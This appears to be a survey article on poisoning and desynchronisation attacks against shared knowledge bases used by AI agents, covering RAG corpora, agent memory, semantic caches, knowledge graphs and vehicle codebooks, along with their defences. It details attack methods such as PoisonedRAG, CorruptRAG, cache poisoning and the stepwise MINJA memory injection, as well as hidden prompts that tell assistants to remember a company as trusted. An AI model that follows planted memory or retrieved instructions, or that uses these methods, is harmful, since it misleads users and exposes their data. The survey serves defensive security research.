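# Poisoning and desynchronisation attacks on knowledge bases shared by learning agents

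## What a shared knowledge base is and how it can be attacked

A shared knowledge base is a store of information that several learned models consult when they answer a question or choose an action. A firm's customer-service assistants may all search the same folder of policy documents. Software agents on one project may keep notes in a common memory, so that each can use what another found out earlier. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient records can jointly train a diagnostic model, in which case they share the model itself.

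Attackers can exploit such a store in two ways. In *poisoning*, the attacker gets content into the store that makes its readers behave as the attacker wants. In *desynchronisation*, the attacker causes agents that should share the same knowledge to hold or read different versions of it. Several fields study these attacks, including machine-learning security, distributed computing and wireless engineering, and each uses its own terms for much the same events.

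### Store, write path and reads

A shared knowledge base consists of a store, a path by which new content enters it, and a way for several agents to read from it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) formalises a single agent's memory system as M = (S, W, R), where S is the persistent store, the function W turns whatever the agent currently has in view into an update to S, and the function R takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. The study excludes stores that several users share, but the notation extends easily to them if there is one S, many parties can trigger W, and each agent i has its own retrieval function R_i.

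The write path includes who may start a write and which checks it must pass before it takes effect. Dash and colleagues report that current agent memory systems typically have no validation step between the model's decision to save something and the save itself.

The most familiar stores hold documents and memory notes. A knowledge graph holds facts as pairs of things with a relation between them, such as "valve 12 feeds tank 3". In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, several agents may learn from one pool of recorded rewards. A store can also consist of model parameters. In federated learning, many clients compute updates to one model from data they keep locally, and a server combines the updates with an aggregation rule (in federated averaging, a weighted mean). A client writes to this store by sending an update and reads from it by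 running the model.

How hard it is to find a bad entry in a knowledge base depends on how the entry is stored. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that an auditor can compare a text note or a graph fact with its source. One system in their survey, MemT-1.0, instead merges each new experience into a matrix of numbers. Before correcting a fact in that matrix, the auditor needs evidence about which updates produced it.

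A large store will not fit into a model's input, so software has to select from it, and the usual method is similarity search. A separate trained model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software computes the embedding φ(q) of the query q and compares it with the embedding v of each entry by their cosine similarity,

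cos(φ(q), v) = φ(q) · v / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. As *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, describes the procedure, the agent takes the k entries with the highest scores and places them ahead of the question in the model's input. A question about refund times can therefore find a note about getting money back within 14 days, with hardly a word in common.

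The formula does not depend on who wrote an entry or whether it is true, so an attacker who can guess roughly what people will ask can write text that is close to the question. *SMSR* adds that the usual separation of data from instructions does not help here, because the model follows a retrieved memory as an example.

### Poisoning, desynchronisation and drift

The *copy* of agent i at time t, written S_i(t), is the version of the shared knowledge base that the agent holds or reads at that moment. If every agent queries one central store directly, the copies are identical. They can differ if agents use downloaded versions, keep caches or search an index that lags behind the store.

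Poisoning occurs when an attacker causes an entry e to be in S_i(t) for at least one agent i, and e moves that agent's behaviour towards what the attacker wants. The entry can be false, true but one-sided, or neither true nor false, such as a change to a model's parameters. This definition is wider than some official usage. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), places poisoning of predictive systems in the training stage, where the adversary inserts or modifies training samples (*data poisoning*) or controls the model and its parameters (*model poisoning*). The definition here also covers a false memory entry that changes the behaviour of a deployed agent without retraining.

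An attacker has desynchronised two agents i and j when it has caused S_i(t) ≠ S_j(t) at a time t when the system's rules require their copies to match. The definition depends on the system's rules because many systems tolerate some lag between copies. How much they tolerate is a design choice called the consistency model. In *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) name three ways to desynchronise agents: disrupt the network connections, manipulate how often updates go out, or tamper with the updated versions. They also wrote that nobody had yet explored the attack or its defences in their field, which builds communication systems around shared knowledge.

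*Drift* is divergence that no attacker caused, either between two copies or between a copy and the world. Among its causes, Guo and colleagues mention agents that withhold sensitive knowledge, the overhead of transmitting updates, and changing surroundings. Drift matters to security because anyone trying to detect an attack would have to distinguish it from drift, which engineers have measured poorly. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey, found no study on monitoring a knowledge base for drift or reconciling nodes after they had diverged. Most designs assumed that the knowledge at both ends was correct and consistent.

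Poisoning and desynchronisation can each occur without the other. If a false entry reaches every agent, then S_1(t) = S_2(t) = … = S_n(t), and all the copies contain the same falsehood. Conversely, one agent may hold Monday's price and another Tuesday's, so the copies differ although each entry was true when somebody wrote it. The two can also occur together, for instance when an attacker poisons one copy and leaves the rest alone. Comparing copies therefore cannot detect a uniformly poisoned store, and a copy can go stale unnoticed even if each entry is checked for truth as it arrives.

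### Two vehicles and a codebook

Two vehicles, one behind the other, can save radio time by sending numbers in place of sentences. Each carries a codebook, and the receiver looks up every number in its own copy. This is a simple form of semantic communication, in which the sender transmits a compressed meaning and the receiver rebuilds the rest from knowledge that both hold. *Joint Knowledge and Power Management for Secure Semantic Communication Networks* (2025) invokes a "knowledge equivalence principle", under which a receiver can decode a message only with equivalent background knowledge. If code 7 means "brake" in the sender's version of the codebook but "clear" in the receiver's, the receiver will read an instruction to brake as "clear".

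Suppose an attacker with write access changes the meaning of code 7 in version 2 from "brake" to "clear", and both vehicles install the result. When a roadside beacon sends 7 ahead of a blocked lane, both vehicles read "clear" and neither slows down. Comparing version numbers, or even the codebooks line by line, doesn't reveal the error because the two copies match. The vehicles can detect it only by checking messages against the road, for example when a camera shows stationary cars just after a message that the lane is clear. The false entry does harm when the codebook is used with something outside it, here a beacon that still sends 7 to mean "brake". If the attacker had merely swapped two codes, messages between the two vehicles would still have come through correctly, since both would use the same altered table.

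Now suppose version 2 is genuine. The operator has renumbered the codes, "brake" has moved to code 4, and the beacons use the new numbers. An attacker on the network blocks the update from reaching the front vehicle. When that vehicle brakes, it sends 7, following version 1. The rear vehicle looks up 7 in version 2, finds "clear" and keeps its speed. Nobody has written anything false, and neither vehicle has a record of anything unusual. The front vehicle's records show a valid message sent and no update received, as they would on any day without an update. The rear vehicle has received a properly signed message with a valid code. If each message carried the version number of the sender's codebook, the rear vehicle could detect the mismatch at once.

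The same mismatch can arise without an attacker, for example if the front vehicle spent the night in an underground garage and missed the update. Both copies of the codebook and every message would be exactly as they were under the attack, so inspecting the codebooks cannot distinguish the two cases. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the network's log of dropped packets or whether other vehicles in the same garage also missed the update. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that benign drift can have the same effects as malicious desynchronisation, which makes the attack hard to tell from ordinary change.

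Car makers already face this problem with software updates. Uptane, a standard for securing updates to the control units in ground vehicles, covers attackers who block requests and attackers who slow traffic until barely enough arrives to avoid a time-out, so that the connection still seems normal to both ends. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending an update that is "properly signed, but old". The standard also lists long periods offline among the ordinary obstacles to an update. It requires signed notices of whether anything new exists, and a secure way for control units to know the time. With these, a vehicle can tell that its latest notice is old, but not whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary period offline.

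### What attackers control and what they want

An attacker often needs only an ordinary user account to poison a shared knowledge base. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants, on platforms such as Slack and Discord, that extract facts from a group conversation into a shared memory. Messages from any member, or from a hijacked account, can then affect the answers colleagues get. *SMSR* observes that closing the write path is no solution, because the agent needs it to accumulate the context that makes the memory useful.

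An attacker without an account can leave text where an agent will come across it, such as on a web page, in an email or in a shared document. This also works against systems that keep each user's memory separate. Dash and colleagues study this kind of outsider, who cannot read or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model the agent runs. An outsider's attack must meet more conditions than an insider's: the agent must decide to save something, what it saves must be what the attacker chose, and a later query must retrieve it.

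In federated learning, the attacker may be one of the clients, sending malicious updates to the server. Theorists usually assume the worst case, a *Byzantine participant*, which may send anything, including different messages to different recipients.

An attacker who controls the server has even more power, and can edit the store directly or withhold new versions. A dishonest server can also send different recipients conflicting versions of what should be the same message, which is called *equivocation*. Uptane's *Threat Model* includes a case in which attackers show different update bundles to different control units at the same time, leaving the vehicle with incompatible software. The standard is designed to handle an attacker who seizes either of its two repositories, along with the keys stored there, but not both.

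Unlike an outsider with a web page, an attacker who controls only the network cannot write new entries if signatures are in place, but can influence which old ones stay in use. This makes network control very well suited to desynchronisation, though poorly suited to planting a specific lie.

NIST sorts attackers' aims into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. In an integrity attack on a shared store, the attacker typically wants the agents to make a chosen error on one question and behave normally otherwise. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to do enough general damage that the store or the model is no longer worth using. Attackers after private data may want only to read it, but Guo and colleagues warn that an intruder who has gained access to a knowledge base can go on to tamper with it.

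That scheme doesn't list disagreement between agents separately, but a scheme for shared knowledge should. Uptane notes that valid pieces of software can be incompatible with each other, so an attacker can cause a failure using only valid components. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who influence a subset of cooperating agents to delay or bias the group's conclusion. Disagreement can also enable a further attack. For example, an attacker who delays a vehicle's patch can then exploit the known security holes in the old version.

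### Why encryption and authentication are not enough

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. Authentication shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. Without these protections, the attacker on the network could write entries as well as delay them, so Zhang and colleagues call them necessary but insufficient. The fraudulent codebook, for example, could have reached both vehicles encrypted, from the right server and with a valid signature.

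The gap is visible in the formal requirement that Lin and colleagues set for writes to an agent's memory. For every entry m in the memory M_t at time t,

src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1.

The first condition requires the entry to have an identifiable source (⊥ stands for a missing one). The second requires that the policy in force at the time of writing, t_w(m), allowed that source to make that write. Neither condition covers whether m is true, so Lin and colleagues ask for a separate check of the factual basis before an agent acts on a stored value.

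Honest writers can fail that separate check. Lin and colleagues give the example of an authorised summariser that turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They also cite experiments in which agents' stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. In those experiments, the agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. Malware inside a trusted package is similarly outside the scope of the Uptane standard.

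Checking facts when they are written to the knowledge base would catch some of this, but it would add overhead and would miss the blocked update, because every entry was correct when the operator issued it. Lin and colleagues therefore want each entry to carry a version identifier and its *provenance*, a record of where it came from, when, and through which steps. In the codebook example, a version number would have exposed the blocked update on the first message. Provenance would have helped the operator find who changed code 7, but only once the operator had some other reason to look.

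## False documents in a shared search corpus

A language model's training data stop at a certain date and leave out private files, such as a firm's contracts. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) supplies missing information by searching a document collection for passages relevant to the user's question and giving them to the model with the question. Many web-search assistants work this way. If several assistants search the same collection, one false document can reach all of them. Unlike poisoning a training corpus, planting such a document does not change any model's parameters.

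### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into short texts and computes an embedding for each. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the study that began this line of research, describes the rest in two steps. First, the retriever (the embedding model and the similarity search) picks the k texts in the collection D closest to the question Q, a set written E(Q; D). Second, the language model receives the question and these k texts, with an instruction to answer from them and to say it does not know if the answer is not there.

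That instruction makes the system useful for recent or private facts. It also makes the system easy to mislead, because even a model that learned the right answer in training is instructed to answer from the texts.

Attackers can often add false documents to a shared corpus easily. Zou and colleagues mention collections built from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and from the web, where anyone can publish a page. An insider can add a file to a company's private collection.

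### Five texts among millions

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks M questions and, for each question Q_i, a false answer R_i. The attacker then adds N texts per question to the collection. If Γ stands for all the added texts, the aim is to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) Σ_i 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ].

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's chosen false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions that get that answer. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model. The attacker also has no access to the retriever in the *black-box* setting, but has its parameters in the *white-box* setting. The white-box setting is realistic because many systems use a retriever that anyone can download.

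An attacker cannot solve this problem directly without access to the model and the collection, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each poisoned text P. Under the *retrieval condition*, P must be among the k texts that the retriever returns for the question Q. Under the *generation condition*, the model must give the answer R when P is its only source. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet, since a text that merely repeats the question will score very high for similarity but contain no answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where I carries the false claim and S makes the whole text similar to the question. A language model drafts I, and the attacker checks that it produces the wrong answer. In the black-box setting S is the question itself, and in the white-box setting an optimiser adjusts the wording of S to raise the similarity score.

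The experiments used three question-answering datasets: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5,233,329, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 web documents). For each dataset, the researchers took 100 questions with a single factual answer, generated a wrong answer to each with GPT-4, and added five texts per question to the dataset's collection. The retriever returned five texts at a time. They tested eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. The black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of the target questions, depending on model and dataset; the paper's headline figure is 90%.

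Attacks that met only one condition usually did much worse. On Natural Questions, adding only the question to the corpus succeeded 3% of the time, although the retriever returned it every time. Adding only the false claim succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the false claim alone succeeded every time, so a plausible lie on the right subject can be enough, even if it isn't tailored to the retriever.

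An attack counts as a success in these figures if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's output, which could include a reply that mentions the false answer only to reject it. When the researchers judged the outputs by hand, GPT-4's success rate on Natural Questions was 92% instead of 97%. Of the five models they compared in this way, only PaLM 2 had a higher rate when people judged.

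The size of the collection offered almost no protection. The black-box attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions when the collection held 21,015,324 Wikipedia texts. A poisoned text has to outrank only the few texts closest to the question, and adding millions of texts about other subjects does not make that harder. The attack worked less often against an agent that ran several searches before answering, but it still succeeded on 52% to 72% of the questions.

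An operator would also be unlikely to notice the poisoning through spot checks. Zou and colleagues ran 1,000 other questions against the poisoned Natural Questions collection. In the black-box setting, the search returned poisoned texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### One text instead of five

Five poisoned texts were enough to fill all five places in the retrieved results. On Natural Questions, about 96% of what the retriever returned was poisoned, so the experiment mostly measured how a model answers when nearly all the text it is given supports the same falsehood.

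Retrieving more texts gives a fairer test. With k = 50 and still five poisoned texts, only about a tenth of what the model reads is false. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA then fell to 41% in the black-box setting and 43% in the white-box setting. Both figures are less than half the original rate but still high for so small a share of the text, and the rate rises again if the attacker adds more poisoned texts.

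In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini examine the top five texts for each of 50 Natural Questions queries in an unpoisoned system. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer, so an attacker who injects five texts can easily outnumber the correct ones. They argue that injecting that many texts takes more resources and is easier to detect, and their own attack, CorruptRAG, injects only one text per question.

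An attacker who adds only one false text cannot outnumber the correct ones, so the attacker has to discredit them. CorruptRAG's text implies that sources giving the correct answer are out of date and presents the false answer as the latest information. This exploits a model's reasonable preference for newer information, such as a new price over an old one. A second variant uses a language model to rewrite the text as a coherent piece of false knowledge, which is meant to mislead the system on related questions as well.

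With one poisoned text among five retrieved, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of target questions across the same three datasets and four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo). PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, succeeded on 48% to 83%. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same as k rose from 5 to 30. Retrieving more text is therefore a partial defence against PoisonedRAG but, at least up to k = 30, does little against CorruptRAG.

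Both attacks target a particular wording of a known question, but users may phrase it differently. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each target question five times. The black-box success rates dropped from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG lost five or six percentage points on Natural Questions when the questions were paraphrased in the same way. So the exact wording matters little, but the attacker still has to predict the subject. CorruptRAG's attacker must also know the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider easy to obtain by asking the system before the attack.

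The main tests used questions with one short factual answer, but people also ask assistants for advice, where it is less clear what would count as a successful attack. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at weighing a single text against several that contradict it, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

### Poisoning a graph

Some systems use graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, in which a language model first extracts a knowledge graph from the collection and the retriever then searches the graph instead of the texts. This helps with questions that require linking several facts.

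Graph-based retrieval also hinders older attacks. According to *KEPo* (2026), an ordinary poisoned text enters the graph with few links to anything else and ranks low in retrieval. Repeating the question in the text doesn't help much, because the retriever no longer ranks the text as a whole. *KEPo* proposes forging "knowledge evolution paths", false accounts of how an established fact developed into the one the attacker wants. These link the false fact to a true one that the retriever already finds.

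*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports the same initial resistance but finds that a single poisoning text can exploit the graph's structure to affect several questions at once. Suppose a plant's graph says that valve 12 feeds tank 3, and an attacker replaces this with a false link to tank 4. The system will give wrong answers about how to isolate tank 3, what fills tank 4 and what a fault in valve 12 would affect. PoisonedRAG would need a separate set of texts for each of those questions. The graph makes the first false answer harder to produce but can make later ones easier.

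### Answers that other users receive

A *semantic cache* saves money by reusing answers. When a question arrives, the software compares its embedding with those of earlier questions. If one is similar enough, the software returns the stored answer without running the language model. Otherwise the model answers, and the software stores the new question and answer. GPTCache, the largest open-source version, requires a similarity of 0.8 by default and keeps up to 1,000 entries. Anyone who can ask a question can therefore add entries to the cache, which is itself a shared knowledge base.

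*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, a paper by Wu, Wang and colleagues for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, shows how to abuse a cache that reuses a model's answers for similar queries. The attacker sends a query that resembles the target question but also steers the model towards a chosen answer. The software stores the query and answer, and a later user who asks the target question gets the attacker's answer. Unlike someone who plants a false web page, this attacker controls the whole prompt, and the query can look harmless. For example, a request to introduce a little-known brand becomes an attack only when the cache returns its answer to someone who asked for the best product.

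In 500 trials per set-up, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache with text answers and 81% with generated images. On three cloud providers' caching services, it succeeded 82% (AWS), 89% (Azure) and 87% (Alibaba) of the time without inside knowledge of the system (a black-box setting). A trial counted as a success if a language model judged that the output had the attacker's intended meaning; people judged the images. The attack also worked when other users paraphrased the target question. In a smaller black-box test on GPTCache, with 20 target questions and 20 paraphrases of each, 95.7% of the paraphrases returned the false answer.

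Alibaba deletes these entries after 10 seconds by default, and Wu and colleagues used the same setting for the other two clouds, so the attacker has to keep sending the query. The poisoning may also lapse when many people are using the service, because new entries push out old ones. Still, a question about breaking news can arrive thousands of times in a few minutes, so even an intermittent falsehood would reach many people.

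Raising the similarity threshold above about 0.95 sharply reduced the attack's success, but it would also defeat the purpose of the cache, which saves money only when it matches questions that people have worded differently. Giving each user a separate cache would also work, but it would save little money because one person seldom asks the same thing twice.

A cache also complicates the clean-up after an ordinary document attack. Deleting the false document does not delete cached answers that the model based on it. Until those answers expire, users who hit the cache get the old answer, while others get the corrected one.

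### Looking for the poisoned text

One defence is to filter out poisoned texts before the model reads them. A common filter uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, on the assumption that tampering makes prose awkward. It performed poorly in *PoisonedRAG*, where any threshold strict enough to catch most poisoned texts also caught a large share of clean ones. This is unsurprising, since half of each black-box text was fluent writing by GPT-4 and the other half was an ordinary question. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because the five texts for each question all differed.

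Asking a language model to spot the attack worked no better against CorruptRAG. The detector caught 95% of texts from prompt injection, a related attack that gives the model an explicit instruction. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean cases, which is worse than random guessing. CorruptRAG's texts contain a false claim but no command, and a false claim about the highest mountain looks much like a true one.

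Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger form of deeper retrieval that brings in more correct knowledge. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate with a single poisoned text on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's two variants still succeeded about 80% of the time.

For caches, the usual filters had F1 scores between 0.37 and 0.53. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of attacks caught.) Wu and colleagues raised this to 0.87 by checking how probable the stored answer is given the new user's question, instead of inspecting only the attacker's query. The check works well when the cache returns "Mount Fuji" as the world's highest mountain. They expect it to be weaker on open-ended questions, where a plug for an obscure product reads like any other recommendation. Dishonest advertisers would also most want to interfere with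 questions of this kind.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, take a different approach and examine the model while it answers. They record its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute, at the last token of the input. They then train a small neural network to place the activations behind correct answers close together and those behind poisoned answers elsewhere. They give each new case the label of its nearest neighbour among 100 labelled examples.

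With five models and the three datasets, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones, with the worst rate on HotpotQA. The results held when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned. But an ordinary text classifier that read the retrieved passages caught 94.6% to 97.7% in the same study, so RevPRAG's use of activations improved detection only modestly. It reduced false alarms more clearly, from 6.3% to 0.9% on Natural Questions and from 7.0% to 1.1% on MS-MARCO.

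False alarms matter because poisoned answers should be rare. If one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of poisoned answers and flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 answers, of which one is real. The ratio could be worse in practice, because Tan and colleagues count false alarms only among correct answers. Their published rate therefore leaves out wrong answers that no attack caused, and Zou and colleagues' default system got 17% to 30% of the target questions wrong before any attack.

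RevPRAG also needs access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a model over the internet cannot run it without the provider's help. The evaluation used attacks from earlier work, none of which was designed to evade this detector, and Tan and colleagues concede that publishing their code may lead to attacks that adapt to it. The 98% therefore describes performance against an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector. The cache defence's score of 0.87 has a similar limitation, because it was measured against the attack that prompted the defence.

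### Answering from isolated passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, separately, and then combines the answers. This avoids the need to recognise poisoned passages, because a poisoned passage can corrupt only its own group's answer before the answers are combined.

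The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote, which suits multiple-choice questions. Take k = 10 passages, of which k′ are poisoned. The poisoned passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean ones, so 10 − k′ clean passages remain. The attacker's best move is to give all k′ votes to the runner-up. The leading answer among the clean votes is therefore safe if

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > k′.

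If every clean passage contains the truth, the lead is 10 − k′, and the condition becomes 10 − k′ > k′, or k′ < 5. The vote therefore tolerates up to four poisoned passages out of ten, and a fifth produces a tie.

The results change if only two passages contain the truth and the model abstains on the other clean passages. The table assumes that poisoned passages displace only the clean passages on which the model abstains.

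| Poisoned passages | Truth in every clean passage (true to false votes) | Truth in two passages (true to false votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1, safe | 2 to 1, safe |
| 2 | 8 to 2, safe | 2 to 2, tie |
| 4 | 6 to 4, safe | 2 to 4, false answer wins |
| 5 | 5 to 5, tie | 2 to 5, false answer wins |

When only two of the ten passages are truthful, the vote can tolerate at most one poisoned passage, and even then it may fail. If the poisoned passage displaces one of the truthful ones, the result is a 1 to 1 tie. Requiring more than half of all ten votes would not help, because two truthful passages could never meet that threshold. This case is not unusual, given how few of the top five texts supported the right answer in the count for CorruptRAG. Xiang and colleagues accept the limit as fundamental, because when poisoned passages are at least as numerous as useful ones, a human reader with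 no other knowledge couldn't reliably find the truth either.

Free-text answers need more than a simple count, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, and the model writes a final answer from them without seeing the passages. An attacker with k′ passages can add at most k′ to any keyword's count. Some keywords are therefore certain to stay or drop out, and the attacker can influence only those just below the threshold. The certification procedure tries every combination of these borderline keywords and records the worst final answer. If there are more than about 15 of them, it certifies nothing.

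For longer answers, a second method sums the next-word probabilities computed from each passage separately. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, which again limits the attacker's influence.

RobustRAG is a certified defence. Its *certified accuracy* is the share of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly, whatever the poisoned passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no guarantee for any question. RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

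The 38% and RevPRAG's 98% measure different things. RevPRAG's figure is an average over the attacks that the researchers tried. The 38% is the minimum under any attack within the limit, and the system will often do better. Xiang and colleagues stress this difference because attackers who adapt have broken many defences that did well in their developers' own tests.

The guarantee's weak point is the limit. The evaluation focused on one poisoned passage in ten. Xiang and colleagues defend this with the example of web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That seems fair for a popular question on the open web, but less convincing for a company wiki to which any employee can add five pages, or for an obscure question that only two honest pages answer.

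Isolation should do well against CorruptRAG, whose text works by discrediting the passages read alongside it. Read alone, it would get one vote like any other passage. Zhang and colleagues tested four defences but not RobustRAG, so this remains a prediction. Isolation also multiplies the number of model runs, and it suits questions that one passage can answer. If one document names a drug's manufacturer and another names the manufacturer's supplier, neither passage alone shows who supplies the drug's maker. Putting more passages in each group would bring more such pairs together, but it would leave fewer votes, and one poisoned passage would then spoil a larger share of them.

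## Poisoned entries in the memory of language-model agents

A language-model *agent* is a model connected to software tools, so it can read email, run code or send payments as well as answer questions. The model starts each session without the text of the last one, so developers give the agent a long-term memory, which it searches much as a retrieval system searches documents. The agent writes this memory itself, whereas people write most of the documents in a search corpus. It draws on whatever it has just read and done, including any text that an outsider has left for it to find.

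### How an agent's activity becomes memory

Dash and colleagues identify four *write channels*, which differ in what starts a write and what decides its content. In the simplest, the agent receives an explicit instruction to remember a fact and saves the fact as given. The instruction should come from the user, but a language model receives all its input as one stream of text and can't reliably tell a user's request from a sentence on a web page.

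In the second channel, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) tell the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies. The attacker can therefore get text saved without including a command to save it. For example, a network manual might describe re-entering one's password at a certain address as standard procedure. The model could judge this worth saving even if the address belongs to the attacker.

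The third channel is *compaction*, in which the agent summarises a conversation that has ended or grown too long and keeps the summary. The summarising model gives more weight to repeated claims, so a claim that the attacker has planted in several places is likely to be included in the summary.

In the fourth channel, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill. Some agents keep refining their skills and count every run without an error as confirmation. A harmful step in the first version can then carry over into all later versions.

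Companies already use the first channel for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons that hide a prompt in the link. Clicking the button sends the prompt to the visitor's AI assistant and tells it, for example, to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count measures attempts, not how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

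### From one malicious text to a later session

To measure how often such attempts work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email, and the material contains one malicious text. The researchers then inspect the agent's memory, open a new session and ask a related question. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

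The malicious instruction or a paraphrase of it reached memory in 50% of cases, averaged over the two agents. Dash and colleagues call this the attack success rate, although it measures only storage. Of the stored instructions, 41% affected the agent's behaviour in the later session.

HERMES was much easier to poison than OpenClaw. It stored the instruction in 67% of cases, and 65% of the stored instructions later took effect. For OpenClaw the figures were 34% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. This helps it use what it has learned, but also means that a false entry is included in every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model decides to search it.

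The experiments used only one model. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the researchers gave the agent the malicious text in a block labelled as external data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

Like the rest of the study, MPBench leaves out memory that several users share, where the attacker can simply be another user.

### Misdirecting other users through ordinary questions

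Early attacks on agent memory required a good deal of access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes entries directly into the store, and they take effect when a later query contains a trigger the attacker chose. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on average, with poisoned entries making up less than 0.1% of the store. But few attackers can edit a company's database or put a trigger in another user's query.

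*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that assumes all users of an agent share one memory and the attacker can only ask questions and read the answers.

The memory here consists of records (q, R_q), where q is a past question and R_q is the reasoning the agent used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar questions and uses them as worked examples. Suppose the agent serves a hospital, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. The ideal false record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that looks up B. The reasoning has to begin with a *bridging step*, a false claim that justifies looking up B, because otherwise it would not follow from the question.

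Since the attacker can't write this record, the agent has to produce it:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds text that supplies the false claim. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B and stores the exchange.
2. That record is of limited use, because the added text makes the question unlike anything a doctor would ask. The attacker therefore asks again with slightly less added text. The agent retrieves its own earlier record and reproduces the reasoning.
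3. After several rounds the added text is gone. The last record pairs an innocent question with false reasoning, and a doctor's question about patient A is likely to retrieve it.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of victim and target (two patients, two drugs, two products), they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 questions from honest users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions made the agent produce the false reasoning. The attack success rate, here the share of later questions about the victim that the agent answered using the false reasoning, averaged 76.8%. It ranged from 57% for patient numbers in the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions hardly changed, except in the multiple-choice test, where it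 fell by ten percentage points.

These memories were nearly empty at the start, with four honest records for the hospital agents and none for the others. Dong and colleagues therefore varied the number of honest questions from 25 to 100 while keeping the number of attack questions fixed. On MIMIC-III, the success rate fell from 69% to 31%. On a second hospital database, eICU, it fell only from 96% to 89%, and for shopping it barely changed.

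A re-test in January 2026 found a much larger effect from far fewer honest records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, attacked a hospital agent whose memory already held six honest records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate fell to under 7%, from 62% when the memory was empty. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53% to zero.

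The two results are compatible if the effect of honest records depends on their subject. The honest questions in the MINJA experiments had nothing to do with the victim. In the re-test, two of the six records were correct answers about the patient under attack, so they competed with the false ones for the three places in the retrieved results. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, it retrieved the false ones again, and the success rates rose to 38% and 27%.

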